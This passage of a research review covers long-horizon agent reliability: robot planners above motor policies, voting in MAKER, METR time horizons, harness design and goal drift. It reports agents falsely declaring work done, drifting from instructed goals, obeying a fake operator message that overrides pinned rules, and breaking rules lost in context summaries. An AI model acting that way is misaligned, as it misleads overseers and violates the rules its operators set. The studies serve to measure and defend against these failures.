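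Speed is one reason for this division. An object that slips from a gripper 30 centimetres above a table lands in about a quarter of a second. *Hi Robot* (2025) describes a planner that chooses a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks, so only the motor layer could tighten the grip in time. If the object falls without breaking, the planner can send the arm to pick it up again.

Two systems from 2023 sorted errors by layer. One of them, *HiCRISP* (Ming, Lin and colleagues, 2023), distinguished action failures, in which a movement doesn't work, from plan failures, in which every movement works but the robot doesn't reach the intended state. Built-in routines corrected the action failures that the designers had anticipated, and a language model handled the rest. Across seven simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, the routines reduced the number of movements the language model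 generated from 131 to 96 and the number of scene descriptions it needed from 244 to 84. The researchers supplied the descriptions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot could have noticed the errors itself.

*CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) measured what each level contributed. GPT-4 planned how a robot would mix ten cocktails, and a simulator checked whether the robot could carry out each step. Only 5.7% of the plans were executable as first written. A rule-based middle layer fixed simple problems, such as the robot's hands being full, and raised this to 34.8%. When GPT-4 could also replan after being told what had failed and why, every plan became executable. The rules were still worth keeping because they worked almost instantly, while GPT-4 took about half a minute to replan.

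However, replanning did not make the plans follow the recipes more often. About 87% of the executable plans followed the recipe, whichever layers were active. The feedback covered whether the robot could perform each step, but not whether the plan left out an ingredient, such as the triple sec in a Cosmopolitan.

### Does replanning still help after the two levels train together?

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called ORCHID with and without replanning. ORCHID's planner looks at the scene and generates eight images of how it should change as the task progresses. The controller moves the arm to match each image in turn, in bursts of eight small actions, and can't adjust a burst once it has started. If the task is still incomplete after the last image, the planner looks at the scene again and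 generates a new set.

The researchers tested ORCHID on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm performs 34 tasks with blocks, a drawer, a slider and lights. They trained the planner and the controller separately on human demonstrations. Then they ran the two together, added the successful attempts to the training data and retrained both, repeating this cycle three times.

| | Success without replanning | Success with replanning | Share of failures that replanning removed |
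|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 83.3% | 89.8% | 39% |
| After joint training | 92.1% | 95.2% | 39% |

Joint training alone adds 8.8 percentage points to the original 83.3%, and replanning alone adds 6.5. Together they add only 11.9, because both can save some of the same runs. Joint training therefore cuts the benefit of replanning about in half, from 6.5 points to 3.1.

After joint training, replanning still prevented the same share of failures. If it prevents 39% of failures regardless of training, it should cut the failure rate after joint training from 7.9% to 4.8%, which is what Grislain and colleagues measured. There is no sign that better coordination disproportionately eliminated the errors that replanning can fix. But the retrained planner may also have become better at replanning, which could hide such an effect.

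Some of the benefit may come just from trying again. The planner's output varies, so a second set of images may work where the first did not, even if the planner does not use any information from the failure. The simulator also signals when the task is complete. A real robot would have to detect this itself, and could stop too early.

In the examples that Grislain and colleagues examined, the planner sometimes planned the wrong task before joint training, such as turning on a light when the instruction was to move the slider. In other cases it chose the right block but pushed it the wrong way. After joint training, most of the remaining failures in the examples came from fine control, where the plan was sound but the arm didn't carry it out accurately. A new plan lets the arm try the movement again but doesn't make the movement more precise.

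Joint training doesn't necessarily produce a better controller either. In a separate test, the researchers trained a controller only on the system's own successful attempts. When it followed images from human demonstrations, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original controller. But when paired with a planner trained on the same attempts, it did better than the original planner and controller. Part of the improvement therefore came from how well the planner and controller suited each other.

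### Robots with and without a planner

Papers on systems that place a general reasoning model above a VLA report much larger gains. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tested a real robot arm on 30 tabletop tasks, with five trials of each. The VLA succeeded in 16.7% of trials when it received the whole instruction at once, and in 97.3% when the paper's system, Pigey, used Claude Opus 4.7 to choose short commands, check the results and replan. Four of the tasks tested recovery from a disturbance, such as someone moving a roll of tape while the robot was reaching for it. On these, success rose from 2 of 20 trials to 18 of 20.

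Most of the overall gain did not come from correcting physical errors. Of the VLA's 125 failures, 86 began with choosing the wrong object, 38 with faulty reasoning or planning, and only one with a bad grasp. For example, the VLA never picked out the computer mouse when told to find something that controls the cursor on a screen.

TiPToP, an earlier system, plans a grasp and a placement in advance, then executes both without checking in between. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on simple pick-and-place tasks. Pigey used the same grasp planner but checked that the gripper was holding the object before moving on, and it succeeded in all 20. Pigey could also switch to the VLA after two failed grasps, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

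Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, kept the VLA the same and varied the planner above it:

| Tasks | VLA alone | Basic planner | Improved planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simulated | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long, simulated | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions, simulated | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Sorting fruit, real robot | 3 of 15 fruits | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

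The basic planner helped considerably on long tasks but made no difference on short ones, where the robot had to move a single object that the instruction already named. The improved planner received a written description of the scene and notes from earlier attempts at the same task. It reasoned before choosing each command and moved on when a detector classified the last one as complete. In simulation, the scene description specified exactly which objects were touching, information a real robot would not have.

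The real robot worked from camera images alone. In one run it put a fruit in the wrong place, and the planner then had it correct the mistake. However, the test on the real robot had only five trials.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar pattern on long tasks such as sorting rubbish and packing a suitcase. The action model alone scored at most 44% for progress, and adding a reasoning model trained for robotics often raised the score to close to 80%. The failure rate was 22% with this reasoning model as the planner and 44.5% with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planning failures accounted for most of the difference (9% against 25.5%), while failures by the action model differed less (9% against 13%).

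In the tests of *Hi Robot*, the action model worked almost flawlessly when a human expert chose its commands. This suggests that the choice of commands limited performance on those tasks more than the arm's movements did. The upper level also let users correct the robot as it worked. For example, when the robot picked up a bowl while clearing a table and the user said "that's not trash", it put the bowl back.

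A planner cannot make up for everything the action model lacks. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a robot completed an average of 7.35 consecutive steps with a planner and 1.50 without one. But removing recent camera frames from the action model cut the average to 3.76, even though the component that judged progress still had them. The action model needed those frames to choose its next movement.

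Robots with better motor control still need a good planner. Hu and colleagues replaced the VLA with a scripted controller that carried out short commands almost perfectly. The full system then completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks, but with weaker planners the rate fell to nearly zero in the worst case. The controller ignored any command it couldn't parse, so the test probably exaggerates the drop.

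### When a skill wrongly reports success

A planner can respond to a failure only if its input contains some sign of that failure. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a basket. The gripper closes just beside the cup, but the grasping skill completes its movement and reports success. If the planner sees only that report, it has the same information as after a real grasp, so it moves on to the basket. The placing skill may then report success as well, because the gripper opened in the right place. Neither more frequent replanning nor a more capable planner would help, because nothing in the reports indicates that the cup is still on the table.

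Suppose each skill works 80% of the time and reports half of its failures as successes, and the planner repeats a skill whenever it reports a failure. By the formula used for the 100-step task, a step reported as successful has actually succeeded with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, so a chain of five skills succeeds only 55% of the time. A sensor that detects nine out of ten false reports would raise the chain's success rate to 94%.

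Even accurate reports about individual actions may not show whether the task succeeded. Ming and colleagues asked their system to turn off a light in a household simulation. It executed 100% of its actions without an error, but its success rate on the task was zero. The scoring accepted only predefined end states, so it may have missed some valid solutions. Still, a planner that checked only whether each action ran would have found no error to trigger another attempt.

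Pigey avoids relying on the skill's report. A sensor measures how far the gripper has closed, and if the gripper is empty, the system records a failure even if the skill reported success. The sensor can't identify the object in the gripper, so the planner also examines an image from a wrist camera. Even with both checks, the system recorded two of Pigey's four failures as successes. Galanti and colleagues note that an obstructed view can hide a poor grasp.

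Hu and colleagues tested the effect of false reports by corrupting their success detector. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes sharply reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on to the next command too early. Missed successes did less damage because the detector could still report them at the next check. But each error in the experiment was independent of the last. A real detector looking at the same scene may repeat its mistake, leaving the robot stuck on a command it has already completed.

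An accurate detector also helps time the return to the planner. On long simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 57.4% of the time when a detector triggered the return, compared with 52.4% when control returned every eight seconds. That detector had exact information from the simulator. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* offers some evidence that a learned check can work almost as well, since its robot completed nearly as many steps with learned progress checks as with exact feedback.

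### Outdated information and actions that cannot stop

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes how such problems arose on a real indoor robot with wheels and one arm. OpenAI's o3 model chose among skills such as driving, looking, grasping and placing. It received a status message after each skill and could ask for a summary of the scene. The paper reports no success rates, so the tests show how such a system can fail but not how often.

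The robot sometimes put an object down without checking for free space. In a longer test, it had to gather everything onto one table and placed a box there using an outdated view of the surface. This worked only because the table still had plenty of room.

In another test, the user asked for a tool to drive screws. The model chose a screwdriver, despite a warning in its instructions that the screwdriver was hard to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The robot recognised that its arm could not move and waited. When the user released the stop, the robot tried to pick up the screwdriver again. It switched to a power drill only when the user asked for one. The emergency stop probably signalled to the model that the arm was disabled, but not that the grasp was unsafe.

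The planner did prevent one error by choosing the order of actions in advance. The robot had to move a box with a multimeter inside, and inspecting a table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out. The robot therefore inspected the destination first and then fetched the box.

Lima and colleagues also adapted the system to an outdoor farm robot, which they tested only in simulation. When its battery ran low, the robot interrupted its round, recharged and resumed where it had left off. But the planner could check the battery only between skills. If the charge dropped just after a long drive began, the robot could keep moving away from its charging station until the drive ended. The model also checked for events irregularly, despite repeated changes to its instructions. To react in time, the robot would need either a monitor that can cancel a skill while it is running, or long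 drives split into shorter segments.

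## Does a more reliable inner loop make the outer loop unnecessary?

Periodic review by an outer loop would have little left to correct if agents rarely made a wrong move, or if they caught each one before it took effect. There was a hint of this in the robot results, where joint training halved the percentage-point gain from replanning.

### The case for fixing errors at the step

If a check rejects a wrong action before the agent carries it out, nobody has to diagnose or repair the error. A reviewer who arrives twenty steps later has to find the step that went wrong, and the agent then has to undo everything that followed from it. In the experiments described earlier, both the diagnosis and the repair often failed. Rejecting a wrong action beforehand also prevents harm that can't be undone.

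Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took this approach further than anyone else has in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of 2025 that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

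MAKER treats each move as a separate task. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. A program passes both to the next call and discards the rest of the answer, so confused reasoning at move 300 cannot mislead the model at move 301.

For each move, the program sends the model the same question repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then accepts that answer.

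The program also discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and requests new ones. It doesn't try to repair a badly formatted answer, because the bad format suggests that the model's reasoning went wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

### A voting example

Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. With *k* = 3, the votes might come in as right, wrong, right, right, right. This sequence has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). Its mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins, has probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*, so the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every winning sequence, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser.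 In general, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If the model is right 99% of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single vote, 9,801 to 1 for a two-vote lead, and 970,299 to 1 for a three-vote lead. The table shows the chance of completing a whole task without an error.

| Lead required | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
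| 1 (a single answer) | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99% | 36% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Adding one vote to the required lead makes it feasible to run a task about a hundred times as long, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Each step takes about *k* / (2*p* − 1) answers, or 4.1 for a lead of four. In the 100-step task used earlier, a lead of two doubles the work and gives 99% success. Checking every ten steps with a detection rate of 0.9 gives 90% success, but adds only about a fifth to the work if each check takes as much effort as one step.

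Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first few votes settled nearly every step, though one step took 18 rounds.

### Steps known in advance

MAKER has no outer loop in the sense used here, because nothing in it reconsiders the plan. It doesn't need one because Meyerson and colleagues put a correct strategy in every prompt. They did this to test whether models can execute instructions, rather than whether they can work out what to do. If the strategy had been wrong, MAKER's voting process would have executed it just as faithfully.

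The method also needs small steps. If one call covers *m* moves, an answer can match other correct answers only if all *m* of its moves are right, so the share of usable answers shrinks exponentially with *m*. A 1% error rate per move multiplies the work for each useful vote by about 2.7 when a call covers 100 moves, and by about 23,000 when it covers 1,000.

Most work given to agents doesn't come in such steps. When an agent starts fixing a bug, the number of files it will have to read is unknown, and its second step depends on what it finds in the first. Two good fixes may also share almost no code, so the program would need another model to judge whether they are equivalent, and that model can be wrong too. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, also object that the boundaries between steps in real workflows are irregular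 and have to be inferred. They propose a system that learns where to split the work, but they too evaluate it on the Towers of Hanoi.

A more awkward objection is that an ordinary program can often do any task regular enough for MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues accept this for the Towers of Hanoi but defend the puzzle as a test of reliability. They have begun to let agents propose and vote on how to split a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. That would extend voting to the plan, although a multiplication problem still has a known answer and standard ways to split it.

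### When every vote is wrong in the same way

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose the wording of one of the million steps leads the model to the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins that step with probability 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%, so the whole run succeeds at most 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead lowers that limit further, to under 2% with a lead of ten.

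MAKER's errors were mostly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. The excess was largest when a parser tried to repair badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of it. Discarding them helped more by removing answers that tended to be wrong together than by lowering the average error rate.

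Agents' errors on open-ended tasks are further from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts and votes can help with the mixed third. On the tasks it always fails, the agent needs something it doesn't have, such as a fact, a different plan or a correction from someone who understood the request. In the "Alex Turner" run, a vote might well have rejected renaming the account if that was an odd choice even for that model, but it would have approved the change if most of the model's attempts would have taken the same shortcut.

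### Do better models need fewer checks?

Yes, a more reliable inner loop makes the outer loop unnecessary on a task of fixed length. In the 100-step example, checks with a detection rate of 0.9 raised success from 37% to 90%. If a better model errs on 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, success is 90% without a reviewer, and checks raise it to 99%. The checks still prevent about nine in ten failures, but far fewer failures would occur without them.

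People tend to give better models longer tasks, though. If the task also grows tenfold, to 1,000 steps, success is back at 37% without checks and 90% with them. In this calculation, the benefit of checks depends on the expected number of errors in the whole task. With a detection rate of 0.9, checks help most when that number is about 2.6. The agent alone would finish such tasks only 8% of the time, and checks add about 70 percentage points. These figures hold only if the reviewer finds the remaining errors just as easily, which may not be true for stronger models.

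METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has grown quickly. It was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

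An agent that succeeds on half of week-long (40-hour) tasks is highly reliable only on much shorter ones. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

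The one-week figure is rough. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, and the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, it also found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

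The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably reflects real gains in ability.

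Progress has been slower on work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

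*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is loose, because Naam derived those estimates from another capability index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, a gap that large suggests that agents doing everyday research work still make many errors for an outer loop to catch. Reviewers also have the least evidence to rely on in this work, because a test suite can reject a broken program but rejecting a pointless evaluation requires good judgement.

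### What Anthropic and Cursor removed

Companies that build coding agents have to decide which parts of the harness to keep with each new model. In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness for building web applications over many sessions. The first agent listed more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Later agents worked on one feature at a time, tested it, and left notes for the next session. Without this structure, agents tended to attempt the whole application at once, or to look at a half-finished one and declare it done.

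The 2026 Anthropic harness with a separate tester became simpler as the models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh session from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the developer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the developer also stopped dividing the work into short sprints, and the tester examined a complete build instead of each sprint's result.

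The developer kept the tester, which still found serious gaps, including a record button in a music program that captured no sound. The developer also kept the planner, because the builder attempted too little without it. The developer concluded that a tester is worth the overhead when the task is beyond what the AI model can reliably do alone, and that this boundary moves with each new model. This conclusion is close to what the simple model predicts.

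Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in January 2026 on hundreds of agents working on one project for up to several weeks. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The company had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes, but removed it because it held up the work and the workers could already resolve the conflicts themselves. The agents still needed periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting or fixating on one approach.

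The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) cites a browser and a C compiler, both written by agents, as work beyond what the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Both projects are very well specified. Anthropic's compiler agents ran in a simple loop, but they had extensive tests and could compare their results with those of GCC, an existing compiler. Much of the checking came from the environment, so a simple harness can still depend heavily on outside verification.

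None of these reports describes a controlled experiment. The developers changed the model and the harness together, judged many of the results by eye, and had little reason to mention parts that they removed and had to put back. Still, in both companies' reports, the parts they removed had compensated for a specific weakness or coordinated the work, and they kept some review of the overall result.

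### How much is the model and how much the harness?

Chen and colleagues count this among the most important open measurement problems in research on long tasks. They conclude from the literature that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. MAKER is an extreme case, since its small model would almost certainly fail the puzzle in a single attempt.

Time horizons can't settle the question because they measure a model and its harness together. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness for it, such as Claude Code or Codex, and fixes problems that would make it fail for irrelevant reasons. This gives each model a fair chance, but if a newer model has a longer horizon, some of the gain may come from its harness.

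The closest available comparison is a test of the desktop harness StructAgent on three models. Based on the published scores, the harness removed 27% of failures for the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, and 15% for the strongest, MiniMax-M3. The drop from 45% to 15% would fit the idea that better models need a harness less. A very weak model may be unable to act on good feedback, so the benefit could be largest for models of medium strength. These figures measure the effect of the whole harness, not the outer loop alone.

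To separate the two, researchers could run an older and a newer model in four harnesses: a plain inner loop, the loop with a check before every action, the loop with a periodic review against the goal, and the loop with both. Tools, memory, tasks and the total token budget would stay the same. Agents without a review should use the spare tokens for further work or a second attempt, so that gains from extra compute aren't attributed to the review. Another group should stop at the points where the others are reviewed but receive no findings, because the interruption alone may help, as in the experiment where agents improved after an extra look whose result they never saw.

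Suppose the periodic review raises the older model's success rate from 40% to 64%, and the newer model's from 80% to 88%. The gain shrinks from 24 points to 8, but the review removes 40% of the failures in both cases, so it is just as effective with the newer model. If the newer model's success rate rises only to 82%, the review removes just 10% of its failures. Either the newer model now prevents or repairs the errors that the review used to catch, or the review can't find the errors that remain. Counting the faults the review flagged would distinguish these two explanations.

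METR uses about 1,000 runs to measure one model. If each group had that many runs and the runs were independent, the standard error of the newer model's gain would be about 1.6 points, small enough to distinguish a gain of 8 points from one of 2. The tasks would have to include some that the newer model usually fails and some that no program can score. Otherwise, the experiment would test outer loops mainly where they have the least to add.

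## Can periodic checks keep an agent on its original goal?

A periodic review can only bring the work back to the goal the reviewer was given, however capable the model is. It therefore matters whether that goal was right to begin with and is still intact.

### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The two goals called for different stocks, so an agent that pursued one did worse on the other. Each step was a trading quarter, in which the agent read its messages and bought or sold stocks.

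In one test, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 quarters without ordering it to change. In another, the researchers instructed the agent to pursue profit for a while, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measure drift. Drift through action is how much less of its budget the agent invests in the right stocks than it does in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks that the agent bought for the temporary goal and should have sold.

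All four models drifted in at least some conditions. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, scores for drift through action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", removed nearly all of this drift. It did not prevent drift when agents had to switch back from a temporary goal, and longer temporary phases led to more drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through action in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and under pressure to continue, it scored 0.72 for inaction because it failed to sell most of its old stocks, which a reviewer who checked only its latest purchases would have missed.

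The agents' instructions stayed in the context throughout. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead erased the record of the temporary phase but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. The agents were most likely continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. This favours using a reviewer who knows the goal and the current state of the work but hasn't read the whole history.

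### Newer models can inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a strong prompt, all the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, carried over from the earlier study, drifted.

The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

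Asking an agent to state its goal is a weak check. In the 2025 experiments, agents that drifted more also tended to state a different goal, but some of the newer models stated the right goal while pursuing the wrong one.

Confusion about the instructions may explain part of this behaviour. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The task also matters, since most models recovered from inherited drift in a simulated emergency room. Menon and colleagues ran only five or ten simulations per condition, so small differences between models are uncertain.

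These results suggest that replacing a drifting agent with a better one may fail if the new agent receives the full transcript. Ma and colleagues' harness avoids this by passing on only the verified task state and the audit reports.

### How summaries drop the rules

An agent can also lose part of its goal because the harness deletes it. When the record of a run grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The assistant at first refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Several thousand tokens later, the harness summarises the history and leaves out the rule, and the assistant sends the contract when the user asks again.

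Chen tested seven models on nine tasks of this kind. Each began with a rule and ended with a request that would break it.

| What the agent had in its context | Runs in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The rule and the full history | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

The rate of violations after a summary ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 on the same summary with and without the rule. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it. This is strong evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the run, caused the violations.

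The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as deleting a production database.

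Chen made the summaries short on purpose, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. But the losses also build up over a long run, and violations reached 78% after four rounds of summarising.

A reviewer who reads the same summary will probably approve the email, because nothing in the summary forbids it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the harness to keep an unsummarised copy of the rule.

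### Fixing the goal and restating it

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, stores the rules separately and adds them back word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of a set of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history.

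Pinning works only for rules that someone can write down and quote. It also depends on the agent knowing who may change them. When a fake operator message said a new policy had replaced the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Labeling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need to arrive through a channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

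A harness can keep the whole task outside the agent's context in the same way. *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (2026) describes a phone agent with an external record of the task, its progress and its current focus. The record improved success by up to 12% on long tasks across several apps. But if the model that updates the record wrongly marks a subgoal as complete, the agent continues as if that subgoal were done.

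Scheduled reminders of the goal also help, though the measured effects are moderate. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied small models playing customers in conversations with a service agent. They measured drift by how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. Drift levelled off, and to estimate the level, they fitted its turn-to-turn change as *a* + *bD*, where *D* is the current drift. If *b* is negative, drift tends to fall back when it is high, and it settles at −*a*/*b*.

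For LLaMA 3.1 8B, two reminders of the goal lowered this level by about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6. However, the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without abandoning its goal.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD, and other models judged whether it stayed in character. Repeating the full description of the character reduced drift by 35–38%, and a short reminder to follow it reduced drift by 22–27%. The study found no evidence that sending reminders only after signs of drift worked better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

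Corrections that named the changed behaviour reduced drift by 87%. That figure may be too high, because the model that wrote the corrections received scores from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to measure the result. Still, it makes sense that an agent benefits more from learning what has gone wrong than from rereading its instructions.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests a supervisor that checks on an agent during a task. After each update, the supervisor quickly predicts whether stepping in would change the outcome. If it predicts a change, it reasons at greater length and writes an instruction for the agent. In one example, an agent looking for an actress had already found her name but kept searching for information about the film.

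Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor improved results by only 1.84 points, and it worsened results for a team of five agents. The training method continued runs from the same point with and without an intervention, and rewarded the interventions that led to better results. The trained supervisor added 6.66 points for single agents, with fewer than one intervention per task, and 5.34 points for the team. When it was set to intervene most often, the gain for single agents reached 17.11 points.

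Most of these cases resemble a stalled search more than a change of objective, and the supervisor may have helped by contributing its own ideas. Still, the contrast between the trained and untrained versions shows that access to the original goal is not enough. The supervisor also has to judge when to step in and what to tell the agent.

A goal fixed at the start becomes wrong if the user changes their mind. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3.5-122B with simulated users who revised their requests. The agent's mean score was 0.594 when the user did not restate the final request at the end, 0.720 when the user did, and 0.764 when the researchers gave the agent the correct final request directly.

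The harness therefore needs a way to distinguish a legitimate change from drift. *Argus* (2026) requires each revision of the task to include supporting evidence and a recorded decision by an authorised person or manager agent. This keeps an agent from quietly rewriting its own goal, but a manager agent can still authorise a bad revision. In less formal settings, people may also disagree about what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no agreed criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence.

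### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, tests whether agents can stay coherent while managing a simulated vending machine for months, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Results differed widely between models, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. Some of these failures involve no change of goal, since an agent that misreads a delivery schedule may still be trying to make a profit. Arike and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much goal drift contributes to poor results in tests of this kind.

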